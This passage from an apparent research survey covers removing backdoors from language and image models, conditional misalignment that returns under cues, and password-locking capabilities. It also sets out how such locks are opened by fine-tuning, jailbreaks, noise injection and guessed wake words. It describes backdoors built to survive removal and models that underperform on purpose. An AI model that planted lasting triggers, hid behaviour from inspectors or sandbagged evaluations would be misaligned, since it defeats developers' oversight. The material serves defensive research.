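A common way to unlearn a backdoor is gradient ascent, which reverses normal training to make the payload less likely on triggered inputs. Because gradient ascent only teaches the model what not to answer, it can redirect a trigger instead of disabling it, as Chapagain, Hamdi and Filali Boubrahimi (2026) show in *Trigger-Invariant Contrastive Unlearning for Backdoor Removal*.

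Suppose a model sorts news articles into four topics, and an attacker's trigger makes it choose sport. On a triggered article, the model gives sport a probability of 0.90, business 0.06, world news 0.03 and science 0.01. A step of gradient ascent lowers the model's score for sport by an amount proportional to 1 − 0.90 = 0.10. It raises the other scores in proportion to their probabilities, so business gains most, whatever the article is about. After enough steps, the trigger may make the model choose business instead. The attack success rate would then be zero, because it measures only how often the trigger makes the model choose sport, but anyone who knew the trigger could still make the model give wrong answers.

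Trigger-invariant contrastive unlearning (TICU) trains the model to treat an input the same way with and without the trigger. For each clean example, it creates a copy with the trigger and minimises

> loss on the clean example + difference in answers + 0.1 × difference in activity + 0.05 × change in the weights

The difference in answers covers all the probabilities, so moving the trigger's effect from sport to business does not reduce it. Chapagain and colleagues also derive a limit on the trigger's effect. If the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the standard measure of difference between the probabilities with and without the trigger, is at most ε, then adding the trigger can't change the probability of any answer by more than √(ε/2). For an ε of 0.02, the limit is 10 percentage points. It applies only to the triggers and inputs for which the divergence is at most ε.

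TICU doesn't need the exact trigger, but it needs the poisoned training data. It groups the training examples by the activity they produce in the model, looks for small, tight groups that might be poisoned, and estimates the trigger from words or sentence patterns that are unusually common in them. A company that trained its own model on outside data could use this method, but someone who downloaded only the weights couldn't.

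The researchers tested TICU on five models, three classification tasks and three kinds of trigger. They inserted the trigger into every test input and compared accuracy with that of a model retrained from scratch on clean data. TICU came closer to the retrained model than the best alternative in 30 of 45 settings, but it did not always remove the attacker's influence. When the trigger was an unusual sentence structure, TICU brought a Llama model classifying film reviews within 0.4 points of the retrained model's accuracy, compared with 12.1 points for the best alternative. However, the model still misclassified 20% of the relevant reviews as the attacker wanted, compared with 6% under the alternative. In the worst case, a Mistral model sorting news articles remained 31.7 points less accurate than the retrained model.

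These tasks have a fixed list of possible answers, so the difference in answers is easy to calculate. Chapagain and colleagues leave open-ended responses, which can take countless forms, to future work.

### What the remover needs and what it costs

| Method | What the remover needs besides the weights | Measured cost | Test on backdoors built to last |
|---|---|---|---|
| OSFT | The trigger and the situations in which it works | More harmful answers | None |
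| Installing and unlearning B | Examples of the agent's normal work | About 4 points of task success | None |
| Locphylax | Clean examples of the poisoned task | None in accuracy | One trigger from research on lasting backdoors |
| Fine-Mixing | A clean earlier version of the model | None in accuracy | The same trigger |
| NEEDLE | The trigger and a set of harmful requests | Under 1% of ability | None |
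| CROW | Clean examples | 4% to 15% of ability | None |
| TICU | The poisoned training data | Little or none in accuracy | None |

All of these methods were designed for someone with the full weights. A customer of a fine-tuning service could try installing a known backdoor and then unlearning it, since this takes only two sets of training examples. However, a provider that inspects uploads might reject the first set as an attack. Locphylax and NEEDLE require access to the model's internal activity, which such services don't normally offer.

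A remover who doesn't know the trigger for the original behaviour, A, can test only whether B, the behaviour they installed themselves, has gone. In Huang and colleagues' experiments, such a remover could not have told the 15 agents in which A persisted from the 56 in which installing B erased it. Repeating the procedure with different types of trigger might improve the odds of removing A, but nobody has measured by how much.

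The methods also have not been tested against an attacker who prepares for them. None of these experiments used P-Trojan or PersistBD, which make backdoors resistant to ordinary fine-tuning. The methods might still remove those backdoors, because training against a known trigger moves the weights in different directions from the benign training that the installers anticipated. But an installer could prepare for removal too, for example by simulating during training how a defender would install and unlearn a second backdoor, much as Gloaguen and colleagues simulated a user's fine-tuning. Bouger and colleagues acknowledge that attackers could design backdoors whose removal requires unusual internal changes, so that unlearning a more typical backdoor would not affect them.

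## When the trigger stops working, is the behaviour gone?

Most evidence for successful removal so far is a low attack success rate (ASR) on the original trigger. That rate covers only one input pattern, one payload and one rule for recognising the payload. The trigger may still make the model go wrong in a way the rule doesn't count, other inputs may set off the behaviour, or a little training may bring it back. Researchers have looked for all three, mostly in image classifiers. Their findings are much weaker evidence if they didn't run the same test on a model that never had a backdoor.

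### Answers that the scoring rule misses

A 2026 replication of two removal methods shows how much the scoring rule matters. It used seven-billion-parameter versions of Llama and Qwen with a backdoor: if the prompt gave the year as 2024, they replied "I am sorry. I can not help with that" to any request. One method switches off the attention heads most involved in the backdoor. The other subtracts those heads' average activity on triggered inputs from the activity of one layer. The original evaluation counted the backdoor as active only if the exact wording appeared.

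Switching off 32 heads in the Llama model lowered this ASR to about 65%. But 58 of the 256 answers had only changed the wording, for example to "We are sorry", and the model still refused about 99% of the requests. The replication therefore also used a broader measure:

> behavioural ASR = 1 − (share of good answers after removal) / (share of good answers expected without the trigger)

With the subtraction method, 30.5% of the Llama model's answers to triggered prompts were good, compared with an expected 65.6%. The behavioural attack success rate (ASR) was therefore 1 − 30.5/65.6, or about 54%.

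| Reduction achieved by subtraction | Llama | Qwen |
|---|---|---|
| In the ASR for the exact sentence | 95% | 75% |
| In the behavioural ASR | 46% | 28% |

The scoring rule also affected which layer seemed best for the subtraction. On Llama, subtracting at layer 20 gave the lowest exact-sentence ASR, but 69.5% of the answers were still the same refusal, slightly shortened. Subtracting at layer 11 produced about ten times as many good answers.

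The broader measure also has a weakness, because it doesn't distinguish wrong answers caused by damage to the model from refusals that the backdoor still causes. A behavioural ASR of 54% therefore means that the user gets back less than half of the good answers that the trigger took away, not that the backdoor still fires on 54% of inputs. Another language model judged the answers, and its judgements matched a human's on 256 of the 280 answers sampled.

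### Other inputs that produce the payload

Abad, Franch and colleagues (2026), in *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor*, looked for new triggers in image classifiers after disabling the original ones. The payload was a fixed wrong label. They first calculated a backdoor direction d from triggered and clean images, much as NEEDLE does with prompts. Then they adjusted the pixels of a clean image x, within a small limit, to maximise

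> −(loss on the attacker's label) + β × (internal activity on x · d)

The first term makes the attacker's label more likely. The second, weighted by β, favours changes that push the internal activity in the same direction as the original trigger did. The result is an alternative trigger for that one image.

The table gives results for one network, ResNet-18, which sorts small photographs into ten classes, so chance would give a rate of 10%. BAN fine-tunes the model while deliberately disturbing its neurons, and NAD trains it to imitate a clean model's internal activity.

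| Original trigger | Original → alternative, after BAN | Original → alternative, after NAD |
|---|---|---|
| White patch | 12% → 81% | 9% → 63% |
| Slight warping of the image | 9% → 82% | 10% → 68% |
| Faint overlaid picture | 9% → 87% | 8% → 79% |
| Pattern generated for each image | 21% → 74% | 10% → 85% |

Alternative triggers also often survived training against the known original trigger. Training against the alternative triggers did little better. In the model with the white patch, the alternative triggers still worked 98% of the time afterwards, and a new search succeeded on 97% of images.

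These results don't establish that the backdoor survived, because Abad and colleagues did not run the guided search on a clean model. Small, carefully chosen pixel changes can make almost any image classifier give a chosen wrong answer, even one without a backdoor. The second term is meant to rule this out by tying the search to the backdoor, but the direction d points towards the attacker's label, so an ordinary misleading image would probably move along it too. Their formal definition has the same problem, because it counts every internal state that the model classifies under the attacker's label as part of the "backdoor region", including those produced by genuine images of that class.

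In an earlier study, *Breaking the False Sense of Security in Backdoor Defense through Re-Activation Attack*, Zhu, Liang and Wu (2024) searched for one small change to the original trigger that would make it work again on all images. As a control, they ran the same search on clean models.

| Success of the altered trigger | Clean model | Cleaned models, average |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, ten classes of photograph | 85% | 94% |
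| ResNet-18, 200 classes of photograph | 40% | 71% |
| ResNet-18, traffic signs | 53% | 67% |
| VGG-19, ten classes of photograph | 69% | 85% |

On average, the search succeeded 79% of the time on models that had once had a backdoor and 62% of the time on models that never had one. Only the difference of about 18 percentage points is evidence that something remained. The rate on never-backdoored models would probably be even higher in a search like Abad and colleagues', which can tailor the change to each image.

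Neither study tested a language model that writes text. A search can't adjust words by tiny amounts as it can pixels, so a closer equivalent would be a phrase that resembles the trigger, like those that unintentionally set off Souly and colleagues' poisoned model.

### How quickly a removed backdoor comes back

If a cleaned model relearns its backdoor much faster than a model that never had the backdoor learns it, some of the backdoor must have remained. Min, Qin and colleagues (2024), in *Uncovering, Explaining, and Mitigating the Superficial Safety of Backdoor Defense*, used this test on image classifiers. They retrained each model for five passes over 1,000 images. Between one and ten of the images had the trigger and the attacker's label, and the rest were normal.

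| ResNet-18, average ASR over four triggers | Before retraining | After retraining |
|---|---|---|
| Never had a backdoor | 1% | 3% |
| Cleaned by pruning neurons (ANP) | 1% | 84% |
| Cleaned by fine-tuning (FST) | 1% | 94% |
| Cleaned with an estimated trigger (BTI) | 2% | 92% |
| Cleaned with the true trigger | 1% | 2% |

Before retraining, the models' attack success rates (ASR) were too similar to tell them apart. Afterwards, the models cleaned without the true trigger had regained most of the backdoor, while the clean model had learned almost none of it. The test required very few poisoned images. For the backdoor triggered by a small patch, Min and colleagues used five, because ten would have taught a clean model the backdoor too.

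They also examined models partway between the backdoored and the cleaned one:

> weights = (1 − t) × backdoored weights + t × cleaned weights

For most cleaning methods, the attack success rate rose above 20% once the backdoored model made up more than half of the mixture. For the model cleaned with the true trigger, the rate stayed at or below 2% until the backdoored model made up about 80%. The other methods seem to stop as soon as the payload disappears, leaving a model that a few training steps can return to the backdoored behaviour.

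Their remedy, Path-Aware Minimization, uses an estimate of the trigger to train the model to behave well even if its weights move partway back towards the backdoored ones. In the same test, the attack success rate rose only from 2% to 5%. So, at least in small image classifiers, fast relearning is a fault of particular removal methods, and a defender can avoid it without knowing the exact trigger.

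Min and colleagues left testing language models to future work. The same test on a language model would also need very few poisoned examples, because 10 to 20 were enough to install a new triggered behaviour in two of Li and colleagues' models.

### Looking for remains inside the model

Another approach is to look for traces of the backdoor directly, without retraining the cleaned model. Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) did this in *Purifying Backdoored Large Vision-Language Models by Removing Hijacked Directions* with LLaVA, a seven-billion-parameter model that writes text about images. A trigger in the image made the model write "you have been hacked lol". Their cleaning method, OrthoPurify, compares the weight change that turned the public model into the suspect one with the change produced by fine-tuning the public model on a few clean examples for 2 to 16 steps. Most of the main directions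 of the two changes lie within 30 degrees of each other, but one direction in the suspect model's change is more than 70 degrees from anything in the clean change. Deleting that direction from the weights reduced the attack success rate to zero. Keeping only that direction produced a low rate, so the backdoor also depended on the rest of the change.

Yang and colleagues then measured how much of such directions other cleaning methods leave behind:

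> retention = (squared size of the change along these directions after cleaning) / (squared size before cleaning)

Four older methods left at least 0.93 of the squared length, or about 96% of the length itself, while OrthoPurify left at most 0.17, or about 41% of the length. The comparison favours OrthoPurify because it is designed to delete exactly these directions. A different method might leave them in place and stop the payload by changing something else.

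Zhu and colleagues measured internal activity instead of weights. Their backdoor existence coefficient compares models on triggered inputs, using only the neurons that respond most to the trigger. For each layer, it is

> (similarity of cleaned to backdoored − similarity of clean to backdoored) / (1 − similarity of clean to backdoored)

The coefficient, averaged over all layers, is 0 for a model that resembles the clean one and 1 for a model that resembles the backdoored one. It remained well above 0 in models whose attack success rate was almost zero. It was highest after FST, which resets the model's last layer. Resetting that layer can cut the connection between the backdoor and the answer while the earlier layers still respond to the trigger. For most kinds of backdoor, models with a higher coefficient were also easier to reactivate with an altered trigger.

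We can't tell from a model's internal activity alone whether a behaviour is gone. *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* found that recognising a trigger is separate from acting on it. A model that only recognises the trigger does no harm until something reconnects that recognition to the behaviour.

### Bad behaviour that returns in the right context

A model can also acquire a trigger that nobody meant to install. Fine-tuning a model on one narrow kind of bad behaviour, such as writing insecure code, can make it behave badly in general, for example by giving dangerous medical advice (emergent misalignment). Several ways of preventing or removing this work well in standard tests, but in experiments published in 2026, the bad behaviour often came back when a prompt resembled the original training data (conditional misalignment).

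In one experiment, researchers trained a model on insecure code and then on 10,000 examples of helpful, honest and harmless conversation. The model then gave no misaligned answers to eight standard test questions, but still gave some when its instructions resembled a coding task. Mixing the bad data with good data had a similar result. A model whose training data was only 5% insecure code passed the standard test but misbehaved when asked to write its answers as Python strings. Another model, trained on ordinary recipes mixed with recipes for poisonous fish, misbehaved when the conversation turned to the sea.

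A third approach, inoculation prompting, adds an explicit request for the bad behaviour to the training examples. The model then learns to connect the behaviour with that request instead of adopting it generally. In one test, researchers trained GPT-4.1 on false answers, with an instruction to give obviously wrong ones.

| Instruction when testing GPT-4.1 | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|
| None | 0% |
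| Give obviously wrong answers | 10.4% |
| Give obvious answers | 2.4% |

The last instruction is nearly the opposite of the training instruction but shares most of its words. A rate of 2.4% is low, but a developer who tested the model without any instruction would not have seen the behaviour at all.

One likely explanation is that the bad data teaches the model both a general tendency and one tied to particular contexts. Later training on ordinary conversation contains none of those contexts, so it mainly corrects the general tendency. Clean training leaves many backdoors in place for a similar reason. The treatments still usually make bad answers less frequent, even when the cue is present.

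### Narrowing the condition

Dymkiewicz, Farrelly and colleagues, in *Don’t Inoculate Everything*, argue that inoculation prompting leaks because every training example carries the same instruction. The model never sees an example of what to do without it. Their alternative, stratified inoculation prompting, works as follows:

1. A classifier picks out the training examples that almost certainly don't contain the bad behaviour.
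2. These safe examples get a variety of other instructions, including neutral ones, irrelevant statements, and instructions that contradict the inoculation prompt.
3. All the other examples, including doubtful ones, keep the inoculation prompt.
4. The training program repeats the safe examples until they make up a larger share of the data.

The main experiments used 250 different safe examples, repeated to fill a quarter of the 5,000 training positions. They covered five pairs of wanted and unwanted behaviour, such as answering in French and writing everything in capitals. The researchers tested each model with instructions that shared keywords, sentence structure or subject matter with the inoculation prompt but did not ask for the unwanted behaviour. On average, the unwanted behaviour was about as rare as in models trained only on safe examples. The improvement was similar for kinds of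 instruction left out of training, so the models had not just memorised a list of exceptions.

The method depends on the classifier. When the researchers deliberately put bad examples among the safe ones, the unwanted behaviour spread to ordinary prompts. Putting safe examples among the bad ones did little harm.

Dymkiewicz and colleagues acknowledge that their method narrows the condition without removing the behaviour, which still appears under the exact inoculation prompt. Adding some safe answers under that prompt made it a less reliable trigger but did not disable it. They also tied the behaviour to a password that a provider could block. They did not test whether the narrower condition survives reinforcement learning or other later training.

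Narrowing the condition that triggers the behaviour helps a developer who knows the prompt and can keep it out of the model's input. But it makes the behaviour harder to find for anyone else inspecting the model, much as adversarial training did in *Sleeper Agents*.

### An adequate test

A better test of removal would compare the cleaned model with both the backdoored model and a model that never had the backdoor. The results in this table are invented.

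| Measurement | Backdoored | Cleaned | Clean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payload with the original trigger | 96% | 1% | 0% |
| Good answers with the original trigger | 3% | 68% | 70% |
| Payload with near-miss triggers | 20% | 6% | 0% |
| Payload after retraining on five poisoned examples | 97% | 80% | 4% |
| Similarity to the backdoored model's activity | 1.0 | 0.7 | 0.2 |

Judged by the first two rows, the removal succeeded, and users who type the original trigger get nearly normal answers. But the model still responds to some phrases similar to the trigger, and it relearns the backdoor much more easily than the clean model learns it. If we treat the model as a single layer, its backdoor existence coefficient is (0.7 − 0.2)/(1 − 0.2), or about 0.63.

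The near-miss triggers should include paraphrases, phrases with the same keywords or structure, and phrases with the opposite meaning. If the behaviour came from bad training data, they should also use that data's formats and topics. The retraining budget should be as large as possible while leaving the clean model almost unaffected. Research on machine unlearning uses a similar test, called relearning, for knowledge that a developer has tried to remove.

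The clean model is often the hardest part to obtain. If the backdoor came from fine-tuning a public model, the tester can fine-tune the public version on clean data, as Yang and colleagues did. If it came from pretraining, there may be no clean version. The tester also needs the original trigger, both to retrain on poisoned examples and to take the two measurements that use it. Researchers who installed the backdoor can therefore run the whole test, but a company that suspects an unknown backdoor in a downloaded model cannot.

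## Can a password lock keep a capability from unauthorised users?

A developer could release one model to everyone and give only approved users the password for its most sensitive abilities. This protects the abilities only if nobody can use them without the password. In experiments so far, people who can fine-tune the model have usually been able to unlock the abilities without the password, sometimes after training the model on a single example. People who can only send prompts have had mixed success, depending on how the lock works. A newer design puts the key in the arrangement of the weights instead of the prompt. It has resisted the attacks its developers tried, but only on a very small model.

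### Training a lock

The standard experiment comes from Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024), in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*. They wanted to know whether an auditor could uncover abilities that a model does not show in ordinary tests. A lock let them hide an ability whose true level they could measure with the password. For each task x, they trained the model on

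> (x, weak answer to x) and (password + x + password, strong answer to x)

The strong answers came from a model fine-tuned to be good at the task, and the weak ones from a smaller or less capable model. In the general formula for a trigger-based behaviour, U gives the strong answers and f the weak ones. This kind of locked model attempts the task and does badly instead of refusing, so a tester without the password could easily conclude that it lacks the ability.

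The password was an ordinary sentence, "This problem is quite special, read it carefully!" In 80% of the examples with weak answers, the researchers put a wrong password in the prompt, such as "Swordfish are the best fish." This taught the model to respond to the exact sentence rather than to any odd remark.

| Task | Problems | Locked model | Source of weak answers | Attacker's examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
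| Programming | 3,837 | DeepSeek Coder, 7B | Pythia, 1B | GPT-4's solutions |
| Mathematics | 12,500 | DeepSeek Math, 7B | Pythia, 1B | GPT-4's solutions |
| Explaining faults in code | 3,726 | DeepSeek Coder, 7B | Pythia, 1B | Reference explanations |
| Multiple-choice questions | 15,439 | Mistral, 7B | Pythia, 7B | Correct answers |

The researchers then attacked the locked models by fine-tuning them without the password. They used different problems to install the lock, attack it and measure the result.

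### Opening it with worked examples

On the tasks with long answers, training repeatedly on one good example often recovered most of the hidden performance. On multiple-choice questions, recovery took a few hundred examples. Greenblatt and colleagues suggest that a written solution gives the model more information than a single letter does and is harder to memorise.

One solved problem can't teach a model to program, so the ability must already have been in the weights. The example only changed the circumstances in which the model used that ability. The relearning tests on image classifiers relied on the same reasoning.

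Training a locked model on one subject usually unlocked others too. A model trained on 512 examples from one subject usually did about as well on other subjects as a model trained on 512 examples from all of them, although this varied between subjects on the multiple-choice test. Unlocking also carried over between programming and mathematics. Giving each subject its own password did not prevent this, and made the locks less effective even before this training. An attacker might therefore be able to unlock a dangerous subject by training on a harmless one, where good answers are public.

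Recovery fell short in two cases. In one, models trained on reference explanations of faulty code never explained faults as well as they did with the password, however many examples the training included. The gap almost disappeared when the researchers used the strong model's own explanations instead, so the shortfall probably arose because the locked model couldn't imitate the reference explanations well.

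The case where the examples come from a weaker model matters more in practice, because an attacker who wants expert help may be unable to write expert examples. When the examples came from Llama 7B, a mediocre model, the locked model ended up better than Llama 7B but often far below its performance with the password. More examples did not help. The attacker would have to find expert examples elsewhere or rely on training with examples from another subject to unlock this one.

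### Opening it without good examples

An attacker who can't write good answers may still be able to recognise them. Greenblatt and colleagues tested this case with reinforcement learning, using a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. In one version, the locked model wrote 640 answers in each of 50 rounds, or 32,000 in all, and the researchers trained it on the best 64 from each round.

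Reinforcement learning recovered most of the hidden performance in programming and in explaining faults. It did much worse in mathematics, where the model imitated Pythia so closely that it was almost never right. Reinforcement learning can only strengthen answers that the model sometimes gives. A locked model that solves 5% of problems produces about 32 correct answers to train on in a round of 640 attempts, but one that solves one in 10,000 produces none in most rounds.

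An installer could exploit this by making the locked model output nonsense. When the researchers replaced the weak answers with random tokens, reinforcement learning had almost nothing to reward. But good worked examples still opened that lock nearly as efficiently as the others. The attacker can also train the model on a few mediocre examples first and then use reinforcement learning. This combination often reached high performance in fewer steps.

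### Why a lock is easier to open than a backdoor is to remove

An unauthorised user trying to open a password lock wants to change what the model does on inputs without the password, which anybody can write. This differs from removing a backdoor, where the relevant inputs contain a trigger that the person cleaning the model usually doesn't know and so can't reproduce.

The attacker also knows how the model should respond to prompts without the password. If the locked ability is programming, they need programming problems with good solutions. Each training step on these makes the model more likely to give a good solution without the password, which the installer trained it not to do. Someone removing a backdoor can train against it this directly only if they know the trigger.

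The attacker can also tell when the attack has worked by testing the model on more problems, whereas a company that suspects an unknown backdoor has no similar way to check that the backdoor is gone.

### Locks that are harder to open

One objection to these results is that the researchers installed the locks by fine-tuning, which may change a model only superficially. Greenblatt and colleagues therefore trained a toy model of 18 million parameters from scratch with a lock in its training data. It learned to apply a series of simple functions to four digits, but to skip half of the functions without the password. Opening this lock took two to four times as many examples as opening one added later, but the total was still small.

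Developers can also harden the lock by changing the model's internal activity as well as its answers. *The Elicitation Game* (Hofstätter, van der Weij and colleagues, 2025) did this with a technique called circuit breaking, which trains the model so that its internal activity without the password differs from its activity with it. This should leave an attacker less to build on. *LOCKET* (He, Duddu and Asokan, 2025) says this lock resists adversarial prompts but damages the model's other abilities. It did not include the lock in its own attack tests.

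*Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities* (2026), a later paper, covers eleven ordinary password-locked models and treats the hardened lock as the difficult case, calling it the "robustness boundary" of its method. The method records a model's internal activity with and without the password on about 40 questions, then uses the difference to bring out the locked ability on new questions. This can help researchers understand a lock, but an attacker who could make those recordings would already have the password.

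*Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) avoids this problem by starting the model's answer for it, which partly restores the hidden ability without the password. The researchers then compare the model's activity in that state with its activity when locked. Such methods are more useful for finding out how a lock works than for breaking one, because they require the weights, and anyone with the weights can already bring out hidden abilities by supervised fine-tuning (*A Causal Model for Locating and Unlocking Sandbagging in Model Organisms*, 2026).

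Hardening is also limited because the model must keep the full ability for approved users, so the ability is always there for an attacker to reach. Hardening might increase the number of examples needed to reach it, which might stop an attacker who has few, but the attacker never has to teach the ability from nothing. Machine unlearning is different in principle because the developer wants nobody to have the ability.

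*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) reports that training brought out hidden abilities in models based on a 70-billion-parameter Llama, ten times the size of Greenblatt and colleagues' models. But it adds that password-locked models may be easier to unlock than models that underperform because of goals they have developed or reasoning they do while answering. This difference is little help to a developer who wants to protect a capability, because the lock they can install is the kind that may be easier to open.

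### Adding noise to the weights

Noise can reveal a locked ability without any training. In *Noise Injection Reveals Hidden Capabilities of Sandbagging Language Models* (2024), researchers added small random numbers to a model's weights and retested it. They increased the standard deviation of the noise from 0 to 0.01 in steps of 0.0001, with five random draws at each level, which produced roughly 500 noisy copies of each model.

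Noise normally makes a model worse. But in all 17 combinations of model and test where researchers had told the model to underperform, some amount of noise raised its score. Noise also improved the two password-locked models when the prompt lacked the password, but never when the prompt contained it. One plausible explanation is that a little noise disrupts the lock before it disrupts the ability behind it.

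Adding noise works well as a warning sign that a model is underperforming. Depending on the model, 61% to 100% of individual noisy copies of an underperforming model improved by more than the largest gain seen in the same model under normal conditions. Adding noise is less useful as an attack. The attacker needs the model's weights, as well as questions with known answers to identify the best noisy copy, and could use these to fine-tune the model instead.

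### Locks against people who can only send prompts

A company that keeps its weights private faces different risks, such as a customer sharing a password or a thief stealing the access key to its service. Several designs are meant for this situation. *SudoLM* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) uses a secret key to unlock selected areas of a model's knowledge, such as material suitable only for qualified professionals, while users without the key can still access everything else.

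In *Identity Lock*, Su, Gao and colleagues (2025) lock the whole model behind a greeting such as "Hey! SylphicMind!". They add the greeting to the start of 90% of the training questions and keep the correct answers. They leave the other 10% of questions unchanged and replace the answers with "Sorry, I don't know." The method needs only a set of training examples, so a customer of a fine-tuning service can use it. They used OpenAI's service to train GPT-4o mini this way. Without the greeting, the locked model answered only 1% of multiple-choice questions, but 19% of questions in medical conversations. Across six open models, the rate without the greeting was mostly below 5% and never above 14%.

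An attacker might try to guess the greeting. Su and colleagues tested a few guesses against two models, one locked with a common word and the other with an invented one.

| Real wake word | Guess | Questions answered |
|---|---|---|
| Vivid | Bright | 99.8% |
| Vivid | Vibrant | 100% |
| Vivid | Spark | 33.1% |
| Vivid | Random characters | 3.5% |
| SylphicMind | EtherealMind | 99.8% |
| SylphicMind | AiryIntellect | 0.2% |
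| SylphicMind | Spark | 0% |

The model locked with "Vivid" had learned to unlock for something like "a lively word at the start" rather than for "Vivid" itself. The invented word was much safer, but one similar made-up word still opened the lock almost every time. This may be partly because the training data contained no wrong greetings. Greenblatt and colleagues included wrong passwords in their training data, and doing the same here would probably make the lock more exact. Su and colleagues note that a provider could spot somebody making many guesses, but this protection disappears if the weights leak. They tested only guessing, not fine-tuning.

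Jailbreaks are a more serious threat because they don't require guessing the password. He et al. trained password-locked models to refuse locked requests, then attacked them with four kinds of automated jailbreak. They used three models and locked one ability at a time, which gave nine combinations of model and ability. The table shows the attack success rate, which here means the share of answers without words such as "sorry" or "unable". Locket, in the last column, is the researchers' own design.

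| Jailbreak | Password lock | Locket |
|---|---|---|
| Filling the prompt with examples of compliance | 12% to 92% | 0% to 2% |
| Searching for an effective string of characters (GCG) | 25% to 87% | 1% to 3% |
| Refining prompts with another model (TAP) | 55% to 94% | 2% to 3% |
| Learning jailbreak strategies over time (AutoDAN-Turbo) | 68% to 97% | 3% to 5% |

These figures may overstate how much of the locked ability the attacker could use, because an answer without the word "sorry" is not necessarily a good one. Still, a lock that lets through more than two thirds of requests under the strongest attack would be a poor way to protect a paid feature, and a dangerous one needs stronger protection.

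### Moving the key to the provider's server

Locket controls access on the server, so it has no password to steal or share. The provider keeps an unlocked model and trains a low-rank adapter for each feature it wants to sell, such as mathematics or database programming. Each adapter makes the model refuse requests for its feature, and the provider uses latent adversarial training to make the refusals harder to bypass. When a customer logs in, the server attaches the adapter for each feature the customer has not paid for.

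Adapters that each cause refusals can together make the model refuse everything, so the researchers limit the combined strength of the adapters in each layer. An adapter's strength is the most it can stretch any input. Suppose two adapters have strengths of 3 and 2, and their sum has a strength of 4.5. If the limit is 0.8 times the strength of the strongest single adapter, or 2.4, the server multiplies the combined adapter by 2.4/4.5, about 0.53. With limits chosen this way, the models refused every ordinary request for a locked feature, and their scores on other features dropped by at most seven percentage points.

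*Key-Conditioned Orthonormal Transform Gating (K-OTG)* (Khan, 2025) describes a lock that scrambles the model's activity just before it turns into words. The server reorders the numbers, flips some signs and applies a few reflections, so that a list such as (3, −1, 2) might become (−2, 3, 1). With the right key, the server reverses these steps exactly and the model answers normally. Without the key, the last layer would receive a list it can't use, but in practice the server doesn't run the model and returns a fixed "blocked" message instead.

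Khan tested this on models with 1.5 and 3 billion parameters. The right key unlocked its intended kind of task on 91% to 96% of prompts, and a wrong key unlocked it on at most 10%. Each test of ability used only 20 items, which is a very small sample. The scrambling also slowed the models by about 40%.

Both designs depend on the attacker having no access to the server, so neither can protect an open-weight model. Somebody with the weights could unlock every feature of the Locket model by running it without its refusal adapters, with no need for fine-tuning. They could also delete Khan's scrambling step, which is separate from the weights. Khan states this assumption explicitly, and He and colleagues exclude fine-tuning attacks because their customers can only send prompts.

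### A key made of swapped weights

In *Toward Open Weight Models Without Risks*, El Feghali, Patel and colleagues (2026) aim to protect a model whose weights anyone can download. In their Tiered Language Models, the key is a list of instructions for rearranging about 5% of the weights. Anyone can run the model as released, in its public arrangement. An approved user first swaps the listed parts to get the keyed arrangement, which has abilities that the public one lacks.

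Changing the order of a model's parts can change the result even though every number in the model stays the same. Suppose one part adds 4 and a later part multiplies by 3. An input of 2 becomes 6 and then 18. If the two parts trade places, the same input becomes 6 and then 10. In the real models, the key swaps attention heads with heads in other layers, and neurons with neurons in other layers. The key for the model with 180 million parameters contained 2 swaps of heads and 878 of neurons.

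The developers can't add such a key to a finished model. When they swapped 5% of the weights in Qwen3-8B, its score on a general knowledge test dropped from 74.7% to 50.8%. They therefore train the model for both arrangements from the start:

1. Choose the key at random. The weights it moves are the movable weights, and the rest are fixed in place.
2. Pretrain on public text, running it through both arrangements. Update the movable weights using only the gradient from the keyed arrangement. Update the others using the average of the two gradients.
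3. Freeze the fixed-in-place weights. Train the movable ones on the private data, using the keyed arrangement.
4. During this private training, also penalise any change in the public arrangement's answers to public text.
5. Release the weights in their public arrangement and give the key to approved users.

The second step makes the later separation possible. The public arrangement contains the movable weights too, but its errors never adjust them. To get better at predicting text, it has to learn to rely on the other 95%. Private training then changes weights that the public arrangement hardly depends on. The main loss in that stage is

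> loss on private data with the key + 0.1 × change in public answers without the key

where the change is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the old and new probabilities.

El Feghali and colleagues taught a 650-million-parameter model Spanish in this way. Its predictions of Spanish text improved steadily with the key and not at all without it. They also taught the 180-million-parameter model the age, profession, hobby and salary of 400 invented people. It recalled all of the tested facts with the key and none without it.

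Running the keyed arrangement on every twentieth pretraining step adds only about 5% to the computation. In a version that ran both arrangements at every step, the public arrangement needed about 6% more steps than an ordinary model to reach the same quality.

### Attacks on the swapped weights

The developers tested three attacks, using the invented people as the main secret.

In the first attack, the attacker had all the weights and 200 of the 400 biographies, but not the key. They fine-tuned every weight of the public arrangement on those 200 biographies for up to 100 passes, whereas installing the secret had taken about 27 passes through all 400. The attacked model learned the 200 people within a few passes, but it never gave a correct answer about the other 200. Two comparison models with no earlier training on the biographies gave the same result, so the hidden facts gave the attacker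 no measurable advantage.

In the second attack, the attacker has part of the key. The developers applied 5% to 100% of the correct swaps, making 100 random selections at each percentage. Recall stayed near zero until the attacker had more than 90% of the swaps, and then rose steeply.

In the third attack, the attacker looks for the movable weights by their size, because private training tends to leave the movable neurons smaller than the others. An attacker who knew how many parts to look for, and how the key groups them, could identify them with about 54% accuracy, compared with roughly 5% by guessing. The attacker still wouldn't know which parts to swap with each other. Even if the attacker knew 90% of the key and was missing only about 88 swaps, there would be more than 10<sup>150</sup> ways to pair up the remaining parts.

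### What these attacks leave open

El Feghali and colleagues describe the first result as a sharp contrast with password locks, which open after training on a small part of the private data. But they did not run the attack on a password-locked model, and they hid facts about invented people, whereas Greenblatt and colleagues hid skills. A good example of a skill in one subject can bring back performance in others, but nobody can work out one person's salary from another's. Training on half of the facts could therefore help only by giving the model access to its hidden memory of the rest. It is unknown whether that would happen with a password lock.

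A closer comparison would train the public arrangement on a little Spanish text and check whether it learns faster than a model that never had hidden Spanish. If it does, enough of the ability has leaked to help an attacker relearn it. Even if it doesn't, the attacker can still teach the public model Spanish from ordinary books. A lock can't make a skill harder to acquire than it is to learn from other sources, though a lock on secret facts could make them impossible to obtain.

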